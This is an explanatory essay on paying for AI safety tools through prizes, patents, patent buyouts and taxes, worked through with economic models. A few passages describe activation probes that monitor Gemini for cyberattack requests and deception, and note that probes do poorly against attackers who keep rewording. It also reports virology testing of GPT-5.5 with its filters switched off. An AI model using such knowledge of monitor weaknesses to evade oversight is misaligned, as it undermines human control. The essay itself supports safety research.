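# Prizes, patents and taxes as ways to fund AI safety tools

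## What is an AI safety tool, and who would pay for one?

An AI safety tool is a method, program, test or trained component that people use to understand, test or monitor an AI system. AI companies, government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute and small independent groups all make them. A good tool can help every company that builds AI, as well as many people who will never hear of it, which makes it hard to sell for what it is worth. Governments can pay for such work or protect it in several ways, including patents, prizes and grants. *Optimal Taxation of Assets* (Tideman and Mecherikunnel, 2021) proposes another way, in which the government pays a prize to whoever creates certain kinds of asset and then collects the asset's remaining value for the public. With inventions, the public would collect that value through free use, not through a tax.

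### A probe and a virology test

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and one of its cheapest products is the activation probe. When a language model such as Google's Gemini processes a prompt, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations could be used to detect a user asking for help with a cyberattack. They ran prompts already labelled as attacks or as harmless through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations from a layer near the middle. Then they trained a very small model, the probe, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart using only the activations. The probe gives each new prompt a score, and a score above a set threshold triggers a safeguard.

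The probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running Gemini, which has to compute its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read all the traffic could double that cost. The best probes did about as well as language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs probes in the public version of Gemini. But probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones, and even the improved designs did little against attackers who keep adjusting their wording.

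A single probe also doesn't cover every danger. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports on probes that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. A single all-purpose probe raised the detection score by 0.032, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. A company that wants good coverage may have to build several probes, each for a threat it has defined beforehand.

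Testers evaluate a model from the outside by giving it questions or tasks and marking the results. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, made the Virology Capabilities Test its main project of 2025, and OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists it among the outside tests that supplement the company's own. People run such tests because they worry that a model with specialist knowledge of viruses could help somebody make a dangerous virus. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters on biological content switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's sets of expert-level questions. Its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive.

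It is harder to say what a score like that means for the real world, and readers can judge this only if they know how the testers got the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a standard for what companies should disclose about such tests, including what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the company's decisions.

### The five parts of a tool

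Neither the probe nor the virology test is a single object that somebody could sell or give away whole. A safety tool can have up to five parts:

1. The idea. For the probe, this is the insight that a small model can read a large one's activations, together with the formulas for building a good one.
2. The code, meaning the programs that collect activations and train a probe, or that put questions to a model and mark its answers.
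3. The test questions and their answers. The labelled prompts behind a probe belong here too.
4. Components trained for one particular model. Google's finished probe fits Gemini's activations and would produce nonsense on another company's model.
5. Access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and look inside it. Someone without them can usually only send prompts and read the replies.

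Outside researchers occasionally get nearly everything they need to study a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers free interpretability components for every layer of every model in Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. To make them, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, which is far beyond what a university group could do. The components only work with Gemma 3, and the documentation for Google's *Gemma Scope* points researchers who work on the older Gemma 2 to an earlier, separate set. The same method can be used on each new generation of models, but somebody has to pay for the training again.

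### Why private buyers pay too little

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves no less of it for anyone else. The formula for a probe is non-rival because a thousand companies can use it at once, whereas an hour on a computer chip is rival. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, by law or by secrecy, as a testing firm can by keeping its questions secret. A public good is non-rival and open to everybody. The knowledge that DNA is a double helix is a public good, and it would be hard to restrict. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003) note in *Procuring Knowledge*, a survey of ways to fund research, that even the owner of a patent on that fact would struggle to collect a royalty each time someone used it.

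Deadweight loss is the value lost when a price above the cost of supply keeps away people who would have paid more than that cost. Suppose a company charges $10,000 a year for monitoring software, and an extra copy costs it nothing to supply. A university lab won't buy the software if it is worth only $4,000 a year to the lab. That $4,000 of value is lost, and the company earns nothing from the lab.

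Deadweight loss concerns tools that already exist, but another problem can stop a tool from being made at all, because buyers pay only for the benefits they receive themselves. For example, a test might cost $3 million to develop, save the AI company that bought it $1 million in lawsuits and bad press, and spare everybody else $9 million of harm. The test is worth making, but no company acting for profit would pay for it. Economists call the $9 million benefit an externality, which is an effect on people who are not party to the sale.

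The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, describes AI in these terms. Many of the possible harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to spend money on preventing them. Its example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, where the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

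Private companies do pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings loses reputation, so it will pay for a safer one. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. But the AI company may spend too little, because it decides how much to spend on safety before bargaining over its fee, and the agencies keep part of the gain. The model leaves out catastrophes, where the shortfall in safety spending is probably larger because much more of the damage would fall on people who aren't customers of any of these companies.

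Safety research can also benefit companies that didn't pay for it. Once a company has worked out a better way to monitor its models, its rivals can often learn the method for much less than it cost to discover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, cites these spillovers and the large upfront costs of research as reasons to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety research. It calls the product of joint safety research "essentially a public good" and describes public grants as essential.

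Nobody knows how large the funding gap is, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to estimate how much spending would be worthwhile. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the danger from AI and how much of it money could remove. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and nearly always zero in the rest, because the danger was tiny or the spending was ineffective.

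Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion depends heavily on how well safety spending works, which Jones had to assume, and it covers every way of reducing the risk, not just tools. It is a reason to think the gap between current and ideal spending could be very large, but it doesn't show that another million dollars for probes would be well spent.

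Today, AI companies often buy the evaluations of their own systems. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a new profession of evaluators who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

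Legislators can also create buyers. An Illinois law will require advanced AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The law should bring money to auditors, but it is less certain to bring better tools, since a company that has to buy an audit may look for a cheap one.

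### Ways to pay for a tool or protect it

A patent is a legal right to stop others from using an invention for a limited number of years. In return, the inventor must describe the invention publicly. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. Courts will act against someone who steals it, but not against a rival who works out the same thing independently.

A prize pays for a result after it has been achieved. France offered one in 1795 for a way to preserve food for its army and navy, and Maurer and Scotchmer recount that Nicolas Appert won it in 1810 on condition that he publish his technique. A grant pays researchers before they begin, and the funder's main leverage over them is the threat to withhold further money. A contract also commits the buyer in advance, but it specifies the work and a court can enforce its terms.

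Some developers publish their work without payment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drawn up by AI scientists from several countries, identifies areas of safety research that developers would themselves benefit from sharing widely.

### Published is not the same as usable

Publishing an idea, some code or a set of questions lets anyone read it, but that may not be enough to use the tool. Outsiders can study the formulas that Kramár and colleagues published, but they cannot run a probe on Gemini because its activations stay on Google's computers. They could build a similar probe for a model with downloadable weights, but they would have to gather labelled prompts and pay for the computing. Google DeepMind removed most of those obstacles with Gemma Scope 2, though only for Gemma.

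Evaluators face the same obstacle, because testing before release depends on companies volunteering access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single connection with a cap on how much they can send through it. Some now get days with a new model, down from weeks. Costs are rising too. One firm, asked for a harder cybersecurity test, said it would need to buy details of undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

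Access can also come with conditions on what testers may say. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the non-profit's index of AI companies' safety practices, describes an arrangement under which evaluators may publish their findings after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them.

A tool is published when outsiders can read it, but everyone can use it only if they can also get the trained components, model access and computing it needs. Tideman and Mecherikunnel say their scheme could provide "free, unfettered access to all innovations". To do this for safety tools, it would have to lead developers to build tools they would not otherwise build, publish tools they would otherwise keep to themselves, and provide whatever else outsiders need to use them.

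## What does the prize-then-tax scheme propose?

Tideman and Mecherikunnel treat inventions as one part of a plan for how a government should tax everything people own, including farmland, factories, mines and companies like Amazon. They reject a single tax on all wealth because a tax does more damage to some assets than to others. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, but a tax on factories leads people to save less and build fewer factories. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the amount supplied when the reward for supplying it changes by 1%. For land it is roughly zero. Tideman and Mecherikunnel also consider who gains and who loses, and they count an extra dollar for a rich person as worth less than an extra dollar for a poor one.

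### Six kinds of asset

They classify each kind of asset by where its value comes from (nature or society, human effort, or discovery) and by whether it does more good when only some people may use it. A wheat field does, because nobody would plant one if anyone could harvest it, but a chemical formula doesn't, because it is non-rival.

| Asset | Source of its value | Is restricted access efficient? | Treatment |
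|---|---|---|---|
| Land and other useful privileges | Nature or society | Yes | Tax away nearly all the rental value |
| Useless privileges | Nature or society | No | Abolish |
| Capital | Nature or society; effort | Yes | Leave untaxed, except perhaps for a single levy on grounds of justice |
| Intellectual property | Effort; discovery | No | Replace with prizes |
| Mineral deposits | Nature or society; effort; discovery | Yes | Pay the finder a prize, then tax away nearly all the remaining value |
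| Unregulated natural monopolies | Nature or society; effort; discovery | Yes | Pay the founder a prize, then tax away nearly all the excess value |

The right to broadcast on a radio frequency is a privilege worth restricting, because signals would interfere if everybody had it. A privilege is useless if it keeps people out without any such benefit, as a taxi licence might if it only protected existing firms from new ones.

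The last row needs more explanation. In a fully competitive market, a business should be worth what its owners have put in minus the dividends they have taken out, with both sums adjusted for interest. Tideman and Mecherikunnel call a business worth more than this an unregulated natural monopoly, giving Amazon and Facebook as examples. They compare founding one to finding ore, since the founder spots an unused way of organising part of society much as a prospector spots something hidden in the ground. Both need unusual talent, because if ordinary effort were enough, competitors would soon bring the returns down to the ordinary level.

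The scheme awards prizes for discovering the three kinds of asset that somebody has to discover. It taxes assets for which restricted access is efficient and whose value comes partly from something other than human effort. Tideman and Mecherikunnel exempt capital, though it seems to meet both conditions, because whoever supplied the land and minerals that went into a factory would already have paid tax on them.

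The formula for an activation probe belongs with intellectual property in this scheme, while a whole AI company might belong in the last row.

### How a tax can take ten elevenths of an asset's income

For land, Tideman and Mecherikunnel suggest a monthly tax of about 5% of its value. Buyers who expect the tax pay less for the land, and the government applies the 5% to that lower price, so even at this rate the tax wouldn't use up the land's value in under two years.

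Suppose a plot brings in y dollars a month before tax and sells for V dollars. Let t be the monthly tax rate and ρ the monthly interest rate that a buyer could earn elsewhere. Buyers will bid the price up until the income left after tax equals the interest they are giving up:

y − tV = ρV, which means that V = y / (t + ρ).

The government collects tV each month, so its share of the income is t / (t + ρ). With a tax rate t of 5% and an interest rate ρ of 0.5%, its share is 5/5.5, or 10/11.

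For example, a plot that earns $55,000 a month would sell for $11 million without the tax and $1 million with it. The government collects $50,000 a month and the owner keeps $5,000, which is the normal monthly return of 0.5% on $1 million. Whoever owns the plot when the tax is introduced loses $10 million, but later buyers lose nothing because they pay the lower price.

The same rate would apply to unregulated natural monopolies, but only to their excess value. If a company has a market value of $5 billion and its owners' net investment is $2 billion, the tax applies to the remaining $3 billion and is $150 million a month. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the government would use the higher of its market value and the highest takeover bid. For an unlisted company, it would invite bids, and the highest bidder would receive perhaps 1% of the tax as a reward for helping to set the value.

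Minerals work a little differently because mining uses them up. The government would auction the right to mine and charge a fee on what the miner took out. It could do this only if it owned the mineral rights, as many governments do. In the United States those rights belong to the owner of the land above, so the law would have to change first.

### Nobody would pay tax on a patent

Tideman and Mecherikunnel propose no tax on intellectual property, because it "would simply be abolished". Their paper's abstract, read alone, can suggest that an inventor would win a prize, keep the patent and pay a heavy tax on it. It groups innovations with mineral deposits and unregulated natural monopolies, and describes a government that awards a prize and "then collects the remaining value of the asset in taxes".

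They have a good reason to treat it differently. A tax on a patent's value would raise money, but it wouldn't make the invention any cheaper to use. Whatever share the government took, the owner would still profit most by charging the same price as before. The university lab that couldn't justify $10,000 a year for monitoring software would still go without it, so the deadweight loss would remain.

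Restricting access to minerals does no such harm. A mine is worth more when one company runs it than when everybody digs at once, so the government can leave it with one owner and tax that owner.

"Collecting the remaining value" therefore means two different things. Suppose a mineral deposit and an invention are each worth $100 million, and the government pays a prize of $70 million for each. It can collect close to $100 million from the deposit, which covers the prize and leaves nearly $30 million for public spending. It collects nothing from the invention. Users receive the $100 million in value directly, by using the invention for free, and taxpayers pay for the $70 million prize. The public as a whole is about $30 million better off in both cases.

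### How large is the prize?

The government pays the inventor a prize equal to the invention's full value, up to about three times what it cost to develop. Above that point, it pays only a share, called the marginal prize, of each further dollar of value.

Tideman and Mecherikunnel multiply the cost by three to make up for failed attempts. If each attempt costs $10 million and one in three succeeds, inventors spend $30 million on average for every success. They offer three as a rough figure, and it may be too low for risky work. *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2022) cites a study of American start-ups backed by venture capital, in which nearly 75% of the entrepreneurs received nothing when they sold or closed the business. At that failure rate, the multiplier would be closer to four.

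If the people who benefit from the invention are, on average, neither richer nor poorer than everyone else, the marginal prize is

P′ = αe / (1 − Ḡ + αe).

The symbols have these meanings:

- P′ is the extra prize for one more dollar of value.
- α, the Pareto parameter, describes how quickly inventors become rarer as the value of their work rises. If α is 2, a quarter as many inventors create more than $200 million of value as create more than $100 million. Formally, it is the value multiplied by the density of inventors at that value, divided by the share of inventors above it.
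- e is the elasticity of supply. If e is 0.5, a marginal prize that is 10% higher leads inventors to create about 5% more value.
- Ḡ is the average weight that society gives to an extra dollar for the people whose inventions are worth more than the one in question. An average person's dollar has a weight of 1. If Ḡ is 0.25, a dollar for one of these inventors counts as much as 25 cents for an average person.

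As an invented example, take a tool that costs $10 million to develop and is worth $100 million to the public, and suppose that α is 2, e is 0.5 and Ḡ is 0.25. The marginal prize is 1/(0.75 + 1), or about 0.57. The government pays the first $30 million of value in full and about 57 cents for each dollar of the remaining $70 million, which adds $40 million and brings the total prize to about $70 million.

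The formula balances a cost against a gain. Suppose the government raises the marginal prize slightly for inventions worth around $100 million. Every inventor whose work is worth more than that now gets a little extra too. Each dollar of this costs the public a dollar and does the inventor only Ḡ dollars' worth of good, so the net cost is 1 − Ḡ. In return, inventors at around $100 million work harder, and the public keeps 1 − P′ of each new dollar of value they create. The best marginal prize is the one at which another small increase would cost as much as it gained:

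(1 − P′) × αe / P′ = 1 − Ḡ.

Solving this for P′ gives the formula above.

The size of the prize depends on the elasticity e, and the evidence on how inventors respond to money is mixed. Jones draws on work by Akcigit and colleagues, who compared American patents with tax rates over the twentieth century. The elasticity with respect to the share of income inventors could keep was 0.8 or 0.9 among the top tenth of inventors, at most about 0.18 among the rest, and 0.3 for patents overall. In the example, an elasticity of 0.3 would reduce the prize to about $61 million, and 0.85 would raise it to about $79 million. Bell and colleagues, whom Jones also cites, expect taxes on top incomes to have little effect on who becomes an inventor. They compare the career to a lottery ticket, because the tax matters only to the few who win, and those people are rich enough not to miss the money much. A big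 prize that few people will ever win might be a weak incentive for the same reason, though none of these estimates concerns AI safety tools.

The same example shows two other weaknesses in the rule. First, it can fail to pay for work that is unlikely to succeed but still worth trying. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, each success costs $80 million on average. The tool is worth $100 million, so the work is worthwhile, but nobody would do it for a prize of $70 million.

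Second, the rule rewards inventors for exaggerating their costs. Each extra dollar of recognised cost raises the prize by about $1.29, because the government pays in full for three dollars of value that it would otherwise pay for at 57 cents on the dollar. Tideman and Mecherikunnel would use conventional costs, such as $500 for each day of a prospector's time, which makes it harder to inflate the daily rate but no harder to claim extra days.

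### The tax formula behind the prize

The prize formula comes from *A Simpler Theory of Optimal Capital Taxation* (2018), in which Saez and Stantcheva derive the best marginal tax rate on large incomes from capital as (1 − Ḡ) / (1 − Ḡ + αe). The symbols mean the same as before, but refer to income from capital and the people who receive it. Subtracting this tax rate from 1 gives the marginal prize. With the numbers in the example, the taxpayer would pay 43 cents of each extra dollar and keep 57. Tideman and Mecherikunnel therefore describe the prize as "like a wage after taxes".

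The formula gives the amount an inventor should end up with, so it matters whether the government also taxes the prize as income. The scheme itself taxes assets, not prize money, but in the United States prizes for scientific achievements generally count as taxable income. Under guidance from the IRS, the federal tax agency, the only exception is for winners who did nothing to enter, owe no substantial future work in return and have the money sent directly to a charity or a government body. A developer who applied for a prize would fail the first condition.

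Tax cuts in 2017 set the top federal rate at 37%, according to *How to set top tax rates without deterring innovation*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. At that rate, an individual who won $70 million would keep about $44 million. For the winner to keep $70 million, the government would have to announce a prize of about $111 million, although it would get the difference back in tax.

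The tax formula carries over easily to mineral deposits because the public gains from a new deposit through tax revenue, just as it gains from extra capital in Saez and Stantcheva's model. The gain from an invention goes to the people who use it instead, so Tideman and Mecherikunnel add another symbol, G*, for the weight society gives to the person who receives the average dollar of benefit. They introduce G* by analogy with the tax formula and don't derive it.

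It is possible to check this step with a calculation that isn't in their paper. Suppose that general revenue pays for the prize, so that each dollar of prize costs the average person a dollar, while each dollar of benefit from the invention counts as G*. The balance between cost and gain becomes

(G* − P′) × αe / P′ = 1 − Ḡ, which gives P′ = αeG* / (1 − Ḡ + αe).

This agrees with Tideman and Mecherikunnel's formula only when G* is 1. If the users are poorer than average and G* is 1.2, the marginal prize in the example rises from 0.57 to 0.69. Kleven (2025) reaches a similar result for income tax in *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners*, which derives the best top tax rate when high earners' work also affects other people. If those effects fall only on people outside the top group, and an extra dollar for a top earner is given no weight, the share a top earner should keep is the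 usual share multiplied by one plus the benefit to others from each dollar earned. As in the calculation above, a larger benefit to others raises the reward in proportion.

The difference probably matters little for most safety tools. The beneficiaries of a tool that protects the whole population are average people, so G* should be close to 1.

### Who pays, and what the government has to know

The scheme assumes that land taxes will pay for the prizes. Henry George School of Social Science's *Episode 131. Dr. Nicolaus Tideman* introduces Tideman as a Georgist, a follower of the nineteenth-century American writer Henry George, who wanted governments to fund themselves from the value of land. The source of the money affects how big the prizes should be. A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, so raising a dollar costs the public about a dollar. A tax on wages discourages some people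 from working, so raising a dollar that way might cost the public $1.30. In the example, that figure lowers the marginal prize from 0.57 to 0.43 and the whole prize from $70 million to about $60 million, though again the paper contains no such calculation. A government could adopt the prizes without the land tax, but it should then offer smaller ones.

The scheme also assumes that officials can estimate what an invention is worth. This is harder without patents, because nobody sells the invention at a price that would show how much people value it. Tideman and Mecherikunnel would count how many people use an invention and estimate the average benefit per use. They would pay the prize in instalments as the benefits appeared, since the value of a new invention is often unclear at first. In the example, officials who overestimated the tool's value by $20 million would pay about $11 million too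 much.

### Should innovators pay less tax?

Jones, who also estimated how much AI safety spending would be worthwhile, argues that economists have underrated the harm that high taxes on innovators do to everyone else. A manager who works less hard bears most of the loss, but an entrepreneur who works less hard may produce fewer ideas. Because ideas are non-rival, everyone who would have used them also loses.

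In Jones's example, the top tax rate falls from 75% to 50%, so top earners keep twice as much of each extra dollar. In the baseline model, innovators respond by working 15% harder, and their ideas eventually raise GDP by about 7%. The government loses revenue worth 2.5% of GDP. Even if all that revenue had gone to the bottom 90% of people, losing it would reduce their income by only about 2.8%, while the new ideas would raise it by 7%.

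If taxes had no effect on innovation, a top rate of 91% would raise the most revenue in Jones's model. Including that effect lowers the rate to 65%, because less innovation makes the economy poorer and so reduces tax revenue. The best rate for workers, whose wages also depend on new ideas, is 9%. Other plausible assumptions put it anywhere from −26% (a subsidy) to 50%.

Jones doesn't recommend 9%, because the model leaves out too much. The theory also fits poorly with American history, since the top rate was above 90% for much of the 1950s and early 1960s, when the economy grew unusually fast. Kleven estimates, from what happens to other people's earnings when top entrepreneurs move abroad, that a 1% rise in top earnings raises everyone else's by about 0.11%. On that estimate, the best top rate for the United States is lower than standard theory suggests but still higher than the current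 one. Innovators' work probably benefits other people, but how much is very uncertain.

This creates a problem for the part of the scheme that deals with unregulated natural monopolies. Tideman and Mecherikunnel want to tax away most of the excess value of companies like Amazon. Jones uses the idea behind Amazon as an example of innovation that no research subsidy can properly target and that the promise of a high income has to motivate instead. Tideman and Mecherikunnel offer the founder a prize, but they base it on what the company is worth to its owners, which leaves out what customers gain and what other firms learn by copying it. With the numbers used above, the marginal prize would reach 100% if each dollar of excess value also brought outsiders 75 cents of benefit. The founder should then receive all of any further value, and the public would gain nothing by taxing it.

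Jones's argument is less of a problem for inventions, because the government can include the benefits to other people when it sets the prize. For a safety tool, those benefits may be most of the value. In the earlier example of the $3 million test, the company that bought it got only $1 million of the $10 million benefit. If officials count the full $10 million, the prize is about $9.6 million and the test is well worth developing. But nobody will develop it for the $1 million prize that officials would set by counting only the company's savings.

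## When does economic theory favour a prize over a patent?

Suppose a developer has written a monitoring program that 1,000 companies could use. The most they would pay for it ranges evenly from nothing to $1,000, and an extra copy costs nothing to supply. If p is the price in thousands of dollars and q is the number of users in thousands, demand is

q = 1 − p.

If the program is free, all 1,000 companies use it. It is worth $500 to the average company, so the total benefit is $500,000. A developer with a patent would charge $500, the price that maximises revenue per company, p(1 − p), where p is the price in thousands of dollars. Half the companies buy the program, and the developer earns $250,000. The buyers value it at $750 on average and pay $500, so they gain $125,000 in total. The other 500 companies go without the program, which would have been worth $250 to them on average, so the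 deadweight loss is $125,000.

A prize of $250,000 would reward the developer as much as the patent and let everyone use the program. If raising a dollar in taxes costs $1.30, the figure used earlier, funding the prize would do $75,000 of harm, which is less than the deadweight loss of the patent. The prize is better as long as raising a dollar costs less than $1.50.

Now suppose each company's use of the program also prevents $4,500 of harm to people who have no dealings with that company. When the program is free, this outside benefit is nine tenths of the total benefit, the same proportion as for the $3 million test described earlier.

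| | Free access | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using the program | 1,000 | 500 |
| Developer's profit | $0 | $250,000 |
| Benefit to users, after paying | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Outside benefit | $4,500,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $2,625,000 |

The patent now wastes almost half of the program's potential value, because every company that goes without the program also leaves outsiders unprotected. The developer's profit hasn't changed, since outsiders pay nothing. That profit is only 5% of the program's potential value, so a developer who relied on a patent wouldn't spend $300,000 on a program worth $5 million. Even free access may not be enough, because installing the program takes staff time and some companies won't bother, although their use of it would save other people $4,500.

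A real government wouldn't have the figures that make the prize look like an easy choice here. With a patent, the holder's profit comes from sales, so no official has to estimate what the program is worth. Most of the theory is about how much this advantage of patents matters.

### Who knows what an invention is worth?

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts on the assumption that inventors know more than the government. Officials need to know least under a patent system, because inventors pick the projects they expect to sell. To set a prize, officials must know what the result is worth, and to write a contract, they must know what the work should cost. According to *Prizes vs Patents*, a Georgist review of this literature, none of the three gives an ideal outcome in Wright's model. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001), in *Rewards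 versus Intellectual Property Rights*, summarise Wright's result as favouring prizes when the government's information is good enough.

Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) argue in *Intellectual Property* that "intellectual property is not the best incentive scheme" if firms and the government can both observe an innovation's cost and value (quoted by SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation). Someone who defends patents therefore has to show that inventors know something about cost or value that officials don't.

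Shavell and van Ypersele's model has one inventor, who knows the demand for an invention before deciding how much to spend on research. The government knows only how likely each possible level of demand is. Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or $900,000 to its users. The best fixed prize is the average, $500,000, which leads the inventor to spend too much on the minor invention and too little on the major one. A patent might earn $50,000 on the first and $450,000 on the second. Those profits are too small in both cases, and the patent adds a deadweight loss, but the profits rise with the value of the invention. Either system can be better, depending on how widely the possible values vary.

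Shavell and van Ypersele get a clearer result by letting the inventor choose between the reward and a patent. Suppose every invention is worth at least $100,000 to society, and the government offers that amount as the reward. Only inventors who expect to earn less from a patent will accept. Their inventions become free to use, which removes the deadweight loss. They also spend more on research than they would for a patent, and the extra spending is worthwhile because no invention is worth less than the reward. Everyone else takes a patent and behaves as before. The public therefore gains from some inventions and loses on none, and the best reward is higher than this minimum.

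That argument gets stronger when most of the benefit goes to outsiders, because their benefit raises the tool's value to the public without raising the patent's value to its owner. The government can then offer a reward that almost every developer would prefer to a patent. The developer of the monitoring program would take $300,000 over a patent, and the public would get $5 million of value for that money.

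The proof holds only if every qualifying invention is worth something. A worthless product earns nothing under a patent, but its maker would still accept a fixed reward. Shavell and van Ypersele would deal with this by basing rewards on sales, because products that nobody wants don't sell. They also point out that if the government can eventually learn at least as much from sales figures as the inventor knew at the start of the research, rewards are better than patents even without the option.

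Sales reveal much less about the value of safety tools. A company might install a useless monitor because it reassures customers, and the main benefit of a good monitor may be preventing harm to people other than the buyer. The case for an optional reward still holds, but sales can no longer serve as the easiest way to screen out worthless tools.

### Buying the patent at auction

Fixed rewards can also attract people who attach a trivial invention to a popular product. In *Patent Buyouts*, Kremer (1998) imagines General Motors sticking a useless piece of metal onto a Chevrolet and claiming the reward because the car sold well. An AI company could similarly bundle a poor monitor with a popular model.

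Kremer would instead have other companies estimate what the patent is worth. The precedent is the French government's purchase in 1839 of the patent on the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, which it then let people outside England use freely. Kremer's plan works like this:

1. An inventor offers a patent for sale, and companies submit sealed bids for it. The highest bidder would pay the second-highest bid, so there is no advantage in bidding less than the patent is worth.
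2. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's value to a private owner. It offers the inventor that amount multiplied by a fixed markup, and the inventor can refuse and keep the patent.
3. If the inventor accepts, a lottery decides what happens next. Most patents become free for everyone to use, but a few go to the highest bidder, who has to pay.

The government actually sells a few of the patents so that bidders have a reason to work out what each one is worth. They have a one-in-ten chance of having to buy the patent they bid on, whereas they would never pay anything if every patent became free.

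The markup rewards the inventor for benefits that a private owner couldn't collect. Kremer estimates that original research is worth 2 to 3.3 times as much to society as to the inventor, and generally uses the cautious figure of 2. The markup also helps when the inventor knows more than the bidders. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $100,000 and $400,000, with every value equally likely. If the government offered only the bid, the inventor would accept only when the patent was worth less than that. Bidders would foresee this and lower their bids to $100,000, and no inventor would sell. With a markup of 2, bidders could safely bid the average value, $250,000, because the government would then offer $500,000 and every inventor would accept.

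For the monitoring program, bids of about $250,000 and a markup of 2 would produce an offer of $500,000, which is what free access is worth to the program's users. To include the benefit to outsiders, the markup would have to be 20. Officials couldn't apply that markup to every safety tool, because another program with identical sales might bring outsiders no benefit. Bidders would offer the same amount for both patents, so officials couldn't tell from the auction which deserved the larger prize.

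Kremer doesn't recommend auctions for industries with too few bidders, or for those in which patents protect inventions poorly. Tools that only a handful of advanced AI companies could use would probably have too few bidders. In such cases, Kremer suggests multiplying sales after the buyout by an official estimate of the average benefit per sale. Tideman and Mecherikunnel propose almost the same method, which returns the job of estimating value to officials.

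Kremer's plan would also have the government buy inventions together when they are worth more as a set. Suppose two inventions are worth $10,000 each on their own and $100,000 together. Once one is free, the other adds $90,000, so a government that bought them separately could end up paying $180,000, before any markup, for a pair worth $100,000. A probe's code and its labelled prompts are worth little without each other, so a separate prize for each could lead to the same overpayment.

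### When developers can fake the evidence

The auction is open to bribery, because a bidder can raise the inventor's payment at little risk. If the offer depended on the highest bid, a friend of the inventor could bid $1 million for the monitoring program and raise the offer from $500,000 to $2 million, with only a one-in-ten chance of having to buy the patent. Kremer would base the offer on the third-highest bid, so that the inventor had to bribe three companies. The inventor might still manage this in a market with three or four bidders.

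*Prizes and Patents* (Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010) models how the best policy changes when inventors can cheat. An inventor can spend a fixed amount on developing an idea, or secretly spend nothing and make something worthless. The government sees neither the spending nor the quality of the result. Without other evidence, it should offer no prizes, because anyone could collect one for a worthless product. It should instead give every inventor a patent of the same length, since a patent on something worthless earns nothing.

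If a competitor can see how good the invention is, the government can ask both firms and pay the prize only if their reports agree. If they report honestly, prizes alone give the ideal outcome and patents do only harm. But if the inventor can secretly bribe the competitor without limit, the competitor's report is useless and the best policy is again patents alone. Chari and colleagues accept that this result is probably too strong, because real bribes are hard to keep completely secret.

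When faking the evidence is possible but expensive, the best policy can combine a prize with a patent. Suppose a program costs $200,000 to develop, and faking the evidence for a good program costs $80,000. A prize of more than $80,000 would tempt people to cheat, so the government pays $80,000 and the patent has to bring in the other $120,000. If a patent that never expired would earn $250,000, this one has to last long enough to earn 48% of that. If faking the evidence cost less, the prize would have to be smaller and the patent longer.

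Chari and colleagues warn that firms can manipulate prizes based on market evidence. For example, a vaccine maker could secretly buy back its own vaccines to inflate its sales. The
problem is worse for safety tools. The vaccine maker would still have to pay to make each dose, but faking the use of free software is much cheaper. A short script can download a program a million times, and an AI company could run its own tool on all its own traffic.

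Their remedy is less useful because a patent can replace a prize only if its profits would cover the cost of development. If the monitoring program cost $1 million to develop, a permanent patent worth $250,000 would leave the developer $750,000 short, even though the public would gain $5 million from the program. The government would then have to choose between a prize that somebody might cheat to win and no program, so it would do better to pay for audits that make cheating expensive.

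### What a price reveals

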